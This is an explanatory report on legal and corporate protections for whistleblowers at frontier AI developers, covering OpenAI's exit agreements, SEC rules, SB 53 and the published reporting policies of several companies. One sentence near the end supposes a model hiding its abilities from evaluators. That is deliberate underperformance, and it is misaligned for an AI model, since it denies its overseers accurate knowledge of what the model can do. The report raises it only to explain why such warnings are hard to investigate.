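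Employees of frontier developers have more to lose because they receive much of their pay in equity, meaning shares or similar instruments. This equity *vests* (becomes the employee's own) over several years and can be sold only at certain times. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. At that rate, an engineer would build up roughly $1 million to $1.3 million of equity in four years, even if its price never rose.

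### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. The blogger Hasnain quotes Vox's description of a separation letter that gave employees 60 days to sign a release of claims "in order to retain such Units", meaning their OpenAI equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

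A typical retaliation ban would probably not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, because OpenAI's terms put his equity at risk for refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, not for reporting anything. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. The agreement also barred people who signed it from mentioning it, which may help explain why the public did not hear of it for five years.

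Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 with his signature on them. The signature makes his explanation less convincing, though it does not prove that he had read the relevant clause. Kwon said the team had noticed the problem only about a month earlier, but he had signed the separation letter himself.

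On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreement. In the memo, which NBC Los Angeles quotes, OpenAI also promised not to enforce the agreement's non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms (the latter usually restrict recruiting former colleagues). OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents.

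Quartz quotes OpenAI as saying that it would release former employees from these clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of former staff. Outsiders could not easily check who was still bound by a clause, since those people might not have been free to say so.

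The promises also dealt more with criticism and equity than with confidential information. A former employee could now say that OpenAI neglected safety, but she might still breach a confidentiality clause by revealing the test result that led her to think so.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, about a month after the open letter on the right to warn, one or more anonymous whistleblowers told SEC chair Gary Gensler that they had filed a complaint about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. They asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from taking concerns to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 13 July, the Washington Post published the story, and the law firm KKC argued in a press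 release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), that the contracts stopped employees from raising AI safety concerns with federal regulators.

Senator Grassley obtained a copy of the whistleblowers' letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requesting the new versions (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees since 2023 had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. If employees needed that permission, the company would have learned of a report before the government did and could have stopped it.

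The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. This is weak evidence about whether the complaint was sound, because the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without public explanation. The episode had a clearer effect on legislation. When Senators Grassley and Coons introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, Coons's office said that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements had made current and former employees hesitate to approach the government, including Congress.

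### What the SEC's rule forbids

The complaint relied on a rule that predates the frontier AI laws. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids any person to "take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* expressly lists enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement as such an action, with an exception for certain information about the legal representation of a client. If an employee contacts the SEC first, SEC staff may also talk to her without the consent of her company's lawyers.

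A company can break this rule before anyone reports anything. In one case, an employer gave departing staff separation pay only if they signed a statement that they had not filed a complaint against it with any federal agency. The SEC considered this a violation, according to the National Law Review. The statement concerned only the past, but an employee who had already complained would have to lie, reveal her complaint or give up the money. Because the employer settled, no court tested the SEC's interpretation in that case.

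The word "person" also matters because it extends the SEC's rule to the many AI developers that are not listed on a stock exchange. A federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC had no authority to write a rule for everyone, according to the National Law Review.

The rule's main limit is that it covers only possible securities violations. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for help with biological weapons, and an evaluator knows that it skipped the test for one model. She can tell the SEC that the company may have misled investors, and her contract cannot lawfully stop her. If the model is dangerous but the company has not misled investors, she probably has no securities violation to report. The rule also gives her no right to tell California's Attorney General, her managers or the press.

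### Trade secrets

Even without a contract, a company can sue someone who reveals its trade secrets. In 2016, Congress created an immunity for some whistleblowers in section 1833(b) of title 18, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter. A person is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court document that she files under seal, which keeps it from the public. If she sues over retaliation for such a report, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

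Adding attorneys to the list is useful because an employee often needs advice before she knows whether a report is safe. The immunity protects any individual, whatever their job, so it also covers people SB 53 leaves out.

It has several limits:

- The employee must suspect a violation of law. SB 53 lets a safety evaluator warn the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but section 1833(b) does not clearly protect the trade secrets in that warning.
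- The immunity is from *trade secret law*. A company might instead sue for breach of contract, although a court could refuse to enforce a contract that punishes someone for reporting a crime.
- It does not excuse unlawful access, so an employee who breaks into a colleague's files gets no help from it.
- It does not cover disclosure to journalists or the public.

Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, including those with contractors and consultants. The contract may refer to a separate policy document instead, so an employee might sign it without reading about her rights. If a company leaves the notice out, it cannot recover attorney's fees or punitive damages when it sues the person who signed under the federal trade secrets law. The penalty is mild, because the company can still seek ordinary damages.

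### Contract bans in the AI laws

Two clauses of SB 53 directly limit silencing contracts, but only for covered employees. Section 1107.1(a), reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), forbids a frontier developer to enter into or "enforce" a contract that prevents a protected report. The ban on enforcement should stop a company from relying on an agreement that an employee signed before the law existed.

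Section 1107.1(b) forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent reports protected by California's general whistleblower law, such as telling a government agency about a breach of any law. Because the clause covers only entering into a contract, it may not apply to older contracts, although the general law separately bans policies that stop employees from reporting.

Both clauses use the word "prevents", which is narrower than the SEC's "impede". If a contract forbids all disclosure of safety information "except as permitted by law", the company could argue that it does not prevent any protected report. But an employee who does not know what the law permits may still say nothing, and a court would have to decide whether to judge the contract by its wording or by its likely effect.

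A more serious weakness is that SB 53 does not mention former employees, although exit agreements are meant to control what people say after they leave. If OpenAI had offered its old exit agreement in 2026, a departing safety researcher could have argued that she was still an employee when she signed it. The company could have answered that the agreement restricted only what she said after leaving. The legislature could resolve this by adding the words "or former employee" to both clauses.

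Illinois has a similar ban. Connecticut's ban covers only contracts that would let a company punish someone for making certain reports. It would probably prohibit a clause allowing dismissal for such a report, but it might not prohibit a simple promise of silence.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover people who have left a company. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, interprets the ban on waivers in section 3(c) of the Senate bill as overriding non-disclosure agreements. But the bill would not make it illegal to ask people to sign one. A company could give every new employee a contract that seemed to forbid all reports, never enforce it, and still benefit if employees stayed silent because of it.

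Gitau and colleagues propose a clause, modelled on the SEC's rule, that would forbid an employer to impose or maintain any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" protected reports. This is a better test than whether an agreement is enforceable, because it depends on what an employee would think the contract means when she is deciding whether to speak.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act". If a report of a danger revealed trade secrets, a company might argue that the report was unlawful. The immunity in section 1833(b) applies only when the employee suspects a violation of law. Congress could extend it to every report the bill protects.

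### What a contract can still forbid

Suppose a safety evaluator at a large frontier developer in San Francisco signs this invented clause when she takes the job:

> The Employee shall not disclose non-public information about the Company's models, safety tests or security to anyone outside the Company, or disparage the Company. These duties continue after employment ends. Nothing in this agreement prevents the Employee from reporting a possible violation of law to a government agency.

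The last sentence makes the clause look generous to whistleblowers. The table shows what she could do while she still works there.

| What she does | Can the company hold her to the clause? |
|---|---|
| Tells the SEC that the company misled investors about its tests | No, because of the clause's own exception and Rule 21F-17 |
| Gives the Attorney General logs that show a breach of the company's safety framework | No, and section 1833(b) protects her if the logs contain trade secrets |
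| Warns the Attorney General of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | No, because SB 53 protects the report, although the clause appears to forbid it |
| Warns the Attorney General of a lawful danger that could kill ten people | Probably |
| Shows the logs to her own lawyer to ask about reporting a breach | Perhaps under contract law, but she has immunity from trade secret claims |
| Sends the logs to a journalist or an independent safety organisation | Probably |
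| Warns another company that a model could attack its systems | Probably |
| Says in an interview that managers ignore safety staff, without revealing a secret | Probably, because of the non-disparagement part |

The word "probably" is there because other laws may apply and a court may refuse to enforce a contract that harms the public. The third row shows a drafting defect. An evaluator who trusted the clause would conclude that she could report a catastrophic danger only if someone had broken the law. A better exception would mention such dangers and her right to consult a lawyer.

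A product engineer who signed the same clause is probably not a covered employee, so SB 53 would not stop the company from enforcing it against her if she reported a danger that didn't involve breaking the law.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers over information they had allegedly given to an outside safety organisation. None of these rules clearly protects that kind of disclosure, which is covered in the sixth row. Section 1833(b) allows disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so it might protect an employee who gave trade secrets to an organisation in confidence, solely so that it could report a suspected violation to the government. Her argument would be much weaker if she wanted the organisation's own opinion.

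### Which secrets deserve protection

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A thief can use a description of weak security to decide where to attack. Evaluators may also record the exact questions that led a model to give useful instructions for making a pathogen, and publishing those questions could help someone else get the instructions.

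SB 53 reflects this argument. The text in AGORA lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The legislature also found that employees' reports may contain information that would threaten public safety if made public.

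These reasons justify confidentiality clauses but do little to justify non-disparagement clauses, which add only a ban on criticism that reveals no secrets. Such a clause is easiest to defend when two sides settle a dispute and each promises to stop criticizing the other. Even then, a company may most want this promise from a senior safety researcher who left after a serious disagreement, and the public may have the most to learn from that researcher.

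Confidential reporting to an authority addresses much of the concern about exposing secrets. An employee who reports a skipped test rarely needs to hand over model weights or a recipe for something dangerous. She can name the model, give the date and say where the company keeps the logs. If she does disclose trade secrets, Section 1833(b) requires her to do so in confidence, and California exempts her report from public records requests. The Attorney General must also leave trade secrets and security details out of the annual summary of employees' reports.

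SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to protect companies' reports on internal use from unauthorised access and to restrict them to staff who need to know. It sets no equivalent rule for employees' reports, which may contain equally sensitive information. Applying the same rule to both would answer a reasonable objection from developers without restricting what employees can report.

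Confidential reporting does not help if the authority ignores the warning. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose that the federal bill also protect public disclosure if earlier reports have failed, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They acknowledge that protecting direct public disclosure would be unprecedented in the United States. Their proposal excludes classified information, but a private company's model weights and hazardous test results are not usually classified, so the proposal would have to exclude them separately.

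## How reporting channels perform in practice

Whether an employee needs to take a warning outside her company depends largely on how the company handles it internally. No major AI developer publishes figures on how it handles internal warnings, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Outsiders therefore do not know how many reports these companies receive or what happens to the people who make them. The evidence is indirect and consists of policies that some developers have published, assessments of those policies, and studies of reporting channels in other industries.

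### What OpenAI promises

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. It replaced that three-page document with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026, eleven days after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and "anyone else providing services" to the company, so it includes the freelance red-teamers whom SB 53 leaves out. Under the policy, contractors who work for another firm should report concerns to that firm first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's own employees.

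At OpenAI, people can raise a concern with their manager, with the human resources, legal or compliance team, or through the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The line accepts anonymous reports, and the compliance team, which runs it, can exchange messages with reporters without learning their names.

OpenAI then follows one of two procedures, and the difference between them matters a lot for safety researchers:

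- **Misconduct** means a breach of law or company policy, or a danger in the workplace. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator. It promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.
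- **An AI safety concern** is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The compliance team reviews it with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. This review "is not considered a formal investigation". Its purpose is to check that the right people are deciding with enough information, and it has no deadline.

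A skipped safety test could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages severe risks, as an example of a safety concern. But breaking an AI safety law is misconduct, and SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. An employee who reports the skipped test therefore has a better claim to an investigation and to the 30-day update if she describes it as a suspected violation of law.

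OpenAI's policy also defines *good faith* more narrowly than SB 53 defines who may use the channel, requiring a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. An evaluator who reports an unchecked rumour may therefore fall outside OpenAI's promise not to retaliate. But she could argue that the promise covers her, because OpenAI treats a report as bad faith only if the person *knows* it is false or misleading.

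The same channel receives complaints about leaks. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, including to the media, and the compliance team is one of the teams that may investigate it. An employee thinking of reporting a danger might reasonably wonder whether the people who protect her identity could later have to look for the source of a news story.

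### What the other developers disclose

Anthropic's published procedure is narrower and covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. AIWI points out that other misconduct falls under unpublished internal policies. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, that its whistleblowing policy was not yet public. It had released the current procedure by late January 2026 and revised it in the following months. The procedure is written for employees and board members, but outside research partners also seem to be allowed to use it. Reports go through a platform run by NAVEX, a company that sells hotline services.

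Google's code of conduct is public and applies to contractors as well as employees, but its more detailed whistleblowing policies are internal. Meta's whistleblower policy is not public. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta said it was developing a separate procedure for AI risks. As Meta describes it, all reports under this procedure would eventually reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, including any report that accused the Chief AI Officer of ignoring a danger.

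The index collected evidence until 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 began requiring large frontier developers to provide reporting channels. If Meta is a large frontier developer, it was already required to give its covered employees a channel for reporting catastrophic risks, though its existing hotline may have met that requirement. xAI publishes no policy. It declined to answer the 2026 survey, so its entries in the table below come from the previous survey.

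| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | The full policy | The procedure for framework breaches | A general code of conduct | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | A brief statement |
| Who may report | Staff, contractors and other service providers | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Employees and contractors; also former staff and suppliers, by its own account | Employees, under the planned AI procedure | Employees |
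| Who receives reports | Compliance, or several other teams | The officer responsible for the framework | Board members, an ethics officer, legal, human resources or an outside party | Under the planned procedure, the governance team and two executives | Legal, human resources or a manager |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with technical safeguards | Planned for AI risks; a hotline already exists | Yes, but without specified safeguards |
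| Feedback | Within 30 days for misconduct; no deadline for safety concerns | No published deadline | An update within 30 days and an outcome within 90, by its own account | No published deadline | No deadline |

OpenAI has made the clearest changes since SB 53 took effect. It now names the law, links to the Attorney General's whistleblower page, and tells staff that they may report a "potentially catastrophic" safety issue there without notifying the company first. The law was probably one reason for these changes, but OpenAI was also responding to two years of criticism, so the timing alone does not show how much the law contributed.

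AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy still does not mention SB 53's duties to provide monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and an annual notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do all of these things anyway, but an employee deciding whether to use the channel cannot tell from the policy when she should expect to hear back about a dangerous model.

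AIWI also praised OpenAI's policy for letting anyone in the workforce use the anonymous channel. OpenAI therefore does not have to decide who counts as a covered employee before accepting a report.

### How outsiders have scored the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's policy on 29 items. It drew most of them from the EU's Whistleblower Directive and two sets of international guidelines, and added some specific to AI. Each item gets 0 to 10 points, with 0 if the institute has no information. The items fall into five categories, and the overall score is the average of the category scores. The table compares the summer 2026 results with the overall scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published the previous November.

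| Company | Overall, November 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Governance | AI-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between xAI and the rest is large enough to take seriously, even though xAI's score is based on old answers. The order of the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy explicitly provides for it. Correcting that item would raise OpenAI to about 5.6 and almost eliminate Anthropic's lead.

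A second problem favours OpenAI. The institute gave it full marks for promising to acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months, but those deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct, not to AI safety concerns, which have no deadline. If OpenAI got 0 for both items, its score would drop to about 4.8, even after the correction in its favour.

Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. In the 2025 survey, all four developers that answered the question on independence, including xAI, said their investigators could examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval, which was the most favourable option. Another question asked about external disclosures and mentioned journalists, civil-society groups and regulators. OpenAI claimed "full" protection for such disclosures, but its accompanying note referred only to government agencies.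 OpenAI's current policy describes protection for going to the media only in an appendix for the EU.

A score can fall because the evidence has improved. Anthropic got 10 in 2025 for protecting people who responsibly go to the media, when it had published no policy and the institute relied on the company's survey answers. In 2026, the institute had a published document to check and gave the company 0, though nothing suggests that Anthropic withdrew a protection in between.

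The "Governance" column is probably the most informative. It covers whether a company measures how its channel performs, trains its staff and submits the system to an outside audit. Every developer scored 0 except Meta, which earned its 2 points for training. The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the companies that publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so large firms and technology companies can disclose such data.

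The institute warns against judging a company by its written policies. It considers Meta's policy reasonable, but thinks Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. As a better test, it suggests that a company survey its staff anonymously and show that at least 70% agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". A company could publish that figure without revealing anything about a particular report.

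### The campaign for published policies and the surveys of insiders

AIWI launched its campaign on 30 July 2025, according to WIN (2025), an international network of whistleblower organisations. More than 35 organisations and scholars have since signed it. AIWI grades only how much a company discloses. At Level 0 a company states that it has a policy, at Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it publishes evidence of how the system performs. In AIWI's comparison of six developers, only OpenAI reaches Level 1, and none reaches Level 2. The Information reported that an unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

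In a separate review, AIWI compared the 2024 version of OpenAI's policy with the EU directive and with Transparency International's principles for internal systems. Legal scholars and practitioners reviewed the results, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the group that wrote the international standard on whistleblowing systems. AIWI made 13 recommendations and later judged that the 2026 version had at least partly met 8 of them, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical.

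Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for routing reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI has since given its compliance team the central role. AIWI still considers it unclear how independent that team is of the company's lawyers and executives, and notes that the policy offers no right to appeal. It also doubts that employees could enforce OpenAI's promises in court where no statute backs them, because at-will contracts usually preserve the company's discretion.

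AIWI therefore advises insiders to consult their own lawyer before reporting anything serious internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure may mainly reflect how common internal reporting is, rather than how risky it is. AIWI also notes that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter inside their company. To compare the risks, a researcher would need the retaliation rate among people who report internally and the rate among those who go straight to a regulator.

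AI employees' views of their companies' channels are harder to establish. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and concluded that a large share did not know or understand their company's system. One anonymous respondent to its survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using it. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned if someone attended training on whistleblowing. These accounts suggest why people might stay silent, but AIWI gives no sample size with them, so it is unclear how common those reasons are.

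AIWI is running a larger survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. Its questions cover barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which reporting channels employees know about. All are optional, including the one about the employer's name.

This research is hard because AIWI has to confirm that anonymous respondents work at these companies without finding out who they are. It plans to recruit through trusted routes, include questions that only an insider would understand, and look for inconsistent answers. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, and this contradiction could put off the cautious employees it most needs. People with bad experiences may also be more willing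 to take part. The results will be more useful for identifying obstacles than for estimating what percentage of staff trusts a channel.

### Evidence from other industries

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) conducted the largest study of internal reporting. Their records came from NAVEX, whose platform Anthropic uses, and covered nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. They wanted to know whether a large number of reports indicates that misconduct is widespread or that employees trust the channel enough to use it.

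Researchers found that companies with more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less, than otherwise similar companies. Their 2018 article, based on an earlier version of the data, reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of the channel was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the following three years.

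The finding is a good argument against treating a lack of hotline reports as a sign that a company has few problems, but it does not show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Honest managers may account for both results by encouraging employees to speak up and giving them less reason to sue. Stubben and Welch could statistically adjust for characteristics such as size and profitability, but nobody can fully measure the character of a company's managers.

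The study also compares companies by how much their employees used reporting channels. Sarbanes-Oxley already required listed US companies to have a channel. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a law forces a company to create a channel it does not want, which is the situation SB 53 was written for.

For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes submitted inquiries about possible misconduct to the hotlines of nearly 250 companies. At about a fifth of them he ran into an obstacle to reporting, such as a telephone number that no longer worked or an e-mail that came back undelivered. An inspector who asked only whether these companies had a hotline would have missed such problems.

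This design avoids some of the problems with surveys and policy reviews because it tests a channel directly. But it mostly tests the first step, receiving a report. A stranger's inquiry cannot show whether the company would investigate a real allegation against its chief executive or refrain from retaliating against the person who made it. The companies' hotlines may also have improved since the study. For AI developers, the most useful part of the study is its method. At almost no cost, a regulator could send a test message through a developer's anonymous portal and check whether a reply and monthly updates arrive.

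Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. Employees exposed 17%, more than the media or industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). This supports the argument that insiders notice what official monitors miss, although employees exposed only a minority of the frauds.

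Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The researchers also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often receive a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. This is consistent with financial rewards encouraging people to come forward, but healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, including how closely the government examines its bills.

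The sample contains only frauds that became public. If an employee warned the audit committee and the company quietly corrected its accounts, the case would not appear. The study therefore cannot measure how well internal channels work. Most of its cases also began before Sarbanes-Oxley required companies to have such channels.

Surveys of companies show better results. EQS, which sells whistleblowing software, surveyed more than 1,200 companies. According to AIWI, a third of those that had lost money through misconduct uncovered over 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. The companies supplied these estimates themselves and could not count undiscovered losses. AIWI also mentions an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's system among the bottom three. The Future of Life Institute ranks Google near the top, but only compared with other AI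 developers, several of which disclose almost nothing.

### What is known about the EU directive

The EU directive would be the best precedent for a legal duty with deadlines, but the official evidence on it is mostly about legislation. In July 2024 the European Commission reported that all member states had written the directive's main provisions into national law, many of them very late. It also found that several had done so incompletely, including on the conditions for protection and the measures against retaliation. The report did not measure whether companies investigated warnings any better.

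The directive also requires the Commission to assess the impact of these national laws by December 2025. Member states must send the Commission any centrally available statistics on the reports that public authorities receive and the investigations that follow, but they do not have to collect figures on reports made inside companies. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether a rise in external reports means that workers feel safer or that internal channels are failing them.

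Researchers could still learn from how the law came into force. Countries adopted their national laws at different times, so a study could check whether fines or accidents fell first in the countries that acted first. Another study could compare firms just above the 50-worker threshold with firms just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. Either design would come closer to isolating the effect of the duty than comparing companies that chose how seriously to take their hotlines.

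### What may not carry over to AI developers

Even if reporting channels are shown to work well in other industries, they might work less well at a frontier developer, because safety warnings are harder to investigate than the usual hotline complaints about harassment or expenses. For example, the few people able to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities from evaluators may also be working on its release.

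Stubben and Welch could count lawsuits because large companies face many of them, but the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses are rare or have never happened. A decade without one would not prove that a channel works, so researchers would have to study earlier steps, such as how often a report led a developer to repeat a test or delay a release.

Employees of AI developers may be readier to speak up than the average office worker, because they are highly paid, may find another job quickly, and often joined partly because they care about safety. But their equity gives them more to lose than most users of an ordinary hotline have. They may also raise concerns in an open meeting or on an internal message board, so a low number of formal reports might mean only that nobody needed the hotline.

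### How anonymity fails in a small team

An anonymous channel hides the reporter's name, but the report has to contain facts, which can point to the reporter if very few people knew them. Privacy researchers call the group of people who could have sent a message its *anonymity set*. Even in a company with thousands of employees, a report's anonymity set may be tiny.

Suppose a developer with 4,000 employees receives this anonymous report: "The second run of the biological weapons test in March gave a much worse result than the first, and it is missing from the release report." A manager who wants to know who wrote it can narrow the field quickly:

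| What the manager considers | People who could have written it |
|---|---|
| Everyone at the company | 4,000 |
| Staff with access to results of biological tests | 40 |
| Staff who opened the results of the second run | 7 |
| The same group without the two managers whom the report accuses | 5 |

If the five were equally likely to have written the report, each would have a 20% chance of having done so. But one of them, a researcher, objected to the release in a meeting the week before. If the manager thinks this makes her eight times as likely to have written the report as any one of the other four, the probability that she did is 8 ÷ (8 + 4), or about 67%.

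The manager can leave her out of the next project without being certain that she made a report. If he does, there is a 33% chance that he is wrong and that someone who never reported anything suffers for it. Section 1102.5 covers an employee whom the employer only believes to have reported, but she would still have to prove that the employer believed it.

Better software would not have helped her, because the manager in this example uses an access log and his memory of a meeting. OpenAI promises that it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify a reporter, but he doesn't need that metadata. That promise also may not cover every technical trace, since a company that records the web traffic on its laptops might see who visited the portal. AIWI tells people who take its survey to use a personal device and a private network, and the same advice makes sense for anyone sending an anonymous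 report.

The investigation can narrow the group of possible reporters further, because the details that make a report useful also tend to reveal more about its author. For example, the investigator might ask through the portal whether the reporter saw the original file or a copy. If only two people opened the original, an honest answer may identify her. She can refuse to answer or leave such details out of her report, but OpenAI warns that it might be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

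Good security makes whistleblowers easier to identify. A developer has strong reasons to restrict dangerous test results to people who need them, but each restriction reduces the number of possible reporters. If all 40 people with access had opened the second run, there would be 38 possible reporters, excluding the two accused managers. The researcher who spoke up in the meeting would then have an 18% chance of having written the report, instead of 67%. But no sensible company would show hazardous biological results to another 33 people just to protect a future whistleblower.

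A company can do more to protect a whistleblower's identity by limiting what its managers learn. The investigator can paraphrase the report and ask for the records of every biological test that quarter, not just the test in question. Someone outside the division can request them as part of an audit that was already planned. SB 53 requires quarterly reports to officers and directors, who could identify a whistleblower from the original wording of a disclosure. The statute does not specify whether a summary with the identifying details removed would be enough.

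SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, so the reporter's protection depends partly on the company's own rules. OpenAI's policy partly protects staff in the EU by adopting the EU directive's confidentiality rule, which covers both a reporter's identity and any information that could reveal it. A researcher on the same team in San Francisco has only the general promise to share information on a need-to-know basis.

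A ban on searching company records would not quite work, because the investigator may need the same access log to find out who removed the second result. Legislators could instead forbid anyone to use the records to identify a reporter, and forbid the investigator to give managers the list of people who had seen the file. The manager could still identify the researcher by remembering the meeting, so in a team of five, the best protection may be a colleague who is willing to report the same thing.

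## Who enforces the duties, and what stands in the way

An employee who loses her job for reporting a danger can usually sue. It is much less clear who can enforce the duty to open a reporting channel when a company ignores it but retaliates against no one. The table lists who can enforce each duty, how long they have to act, and what the company risks. Courts have barely begun to apply the frontier AI laws, so the entries for those laws rest on the wording of the statutes and on general legal rules.

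| Law and duty | Who can act | Deadline | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53's retaliation ban | A covered employee, in court or through the state's Labor Commissioner | Probably three years in court; one year for the Labor Commissioner | Her losses, attorney's fees and an injunction |
| California, section 1102.5 | Any employee, by the same routes | The same, but probably one year in court for the penalty | The same, plus a penalty of up to $10,000 |
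| California, SB 53's channel and notices | Probably a covered employee; public prosecutors under other laws | Depends on the route | An injunction; SB 53 sets no penalty |
| Connecticut, all duties in section 2 | The Attorney General | None stated | Up to $1,000 per violation, the state's costs and an injunction |
| Connecticut, section 31-51m | The employee | 90 days | Reinstatement, back pay and benefits |
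| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | The employee or the Attorney General | Probably five years for the employee's losses | Her losses, plus statutory damages and a penalty of about $10,000 each |
| Illinois, channel and notices | Nobody expressly | None stated | No express penalty |
| New York, section 740 | The employee | Two years | Her losses, a penalty of up to $10,000 and, in serious cases, punitive damages |

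Employees' deadlines for bringing claims come from older law because none of the AI statutes sets one. Connecticut's deadline is the easiest to miss. If a company in Hartford dismisses a researcher on 1 March, she normally has until 30 May to sue under section 31-51m, and she must first use any available administrative remedy. The new section 2 gives her no claim, so she would have to persuade the Attorney General to enforce it.

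### Which penalty applies in California

The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's whistleblower rules at $10,000 per violation, which it calls meagre. The statute supports that figure over the $1 million that Greenberg Traurig warns employers about, though the maximum is below $10,000 in some cases.

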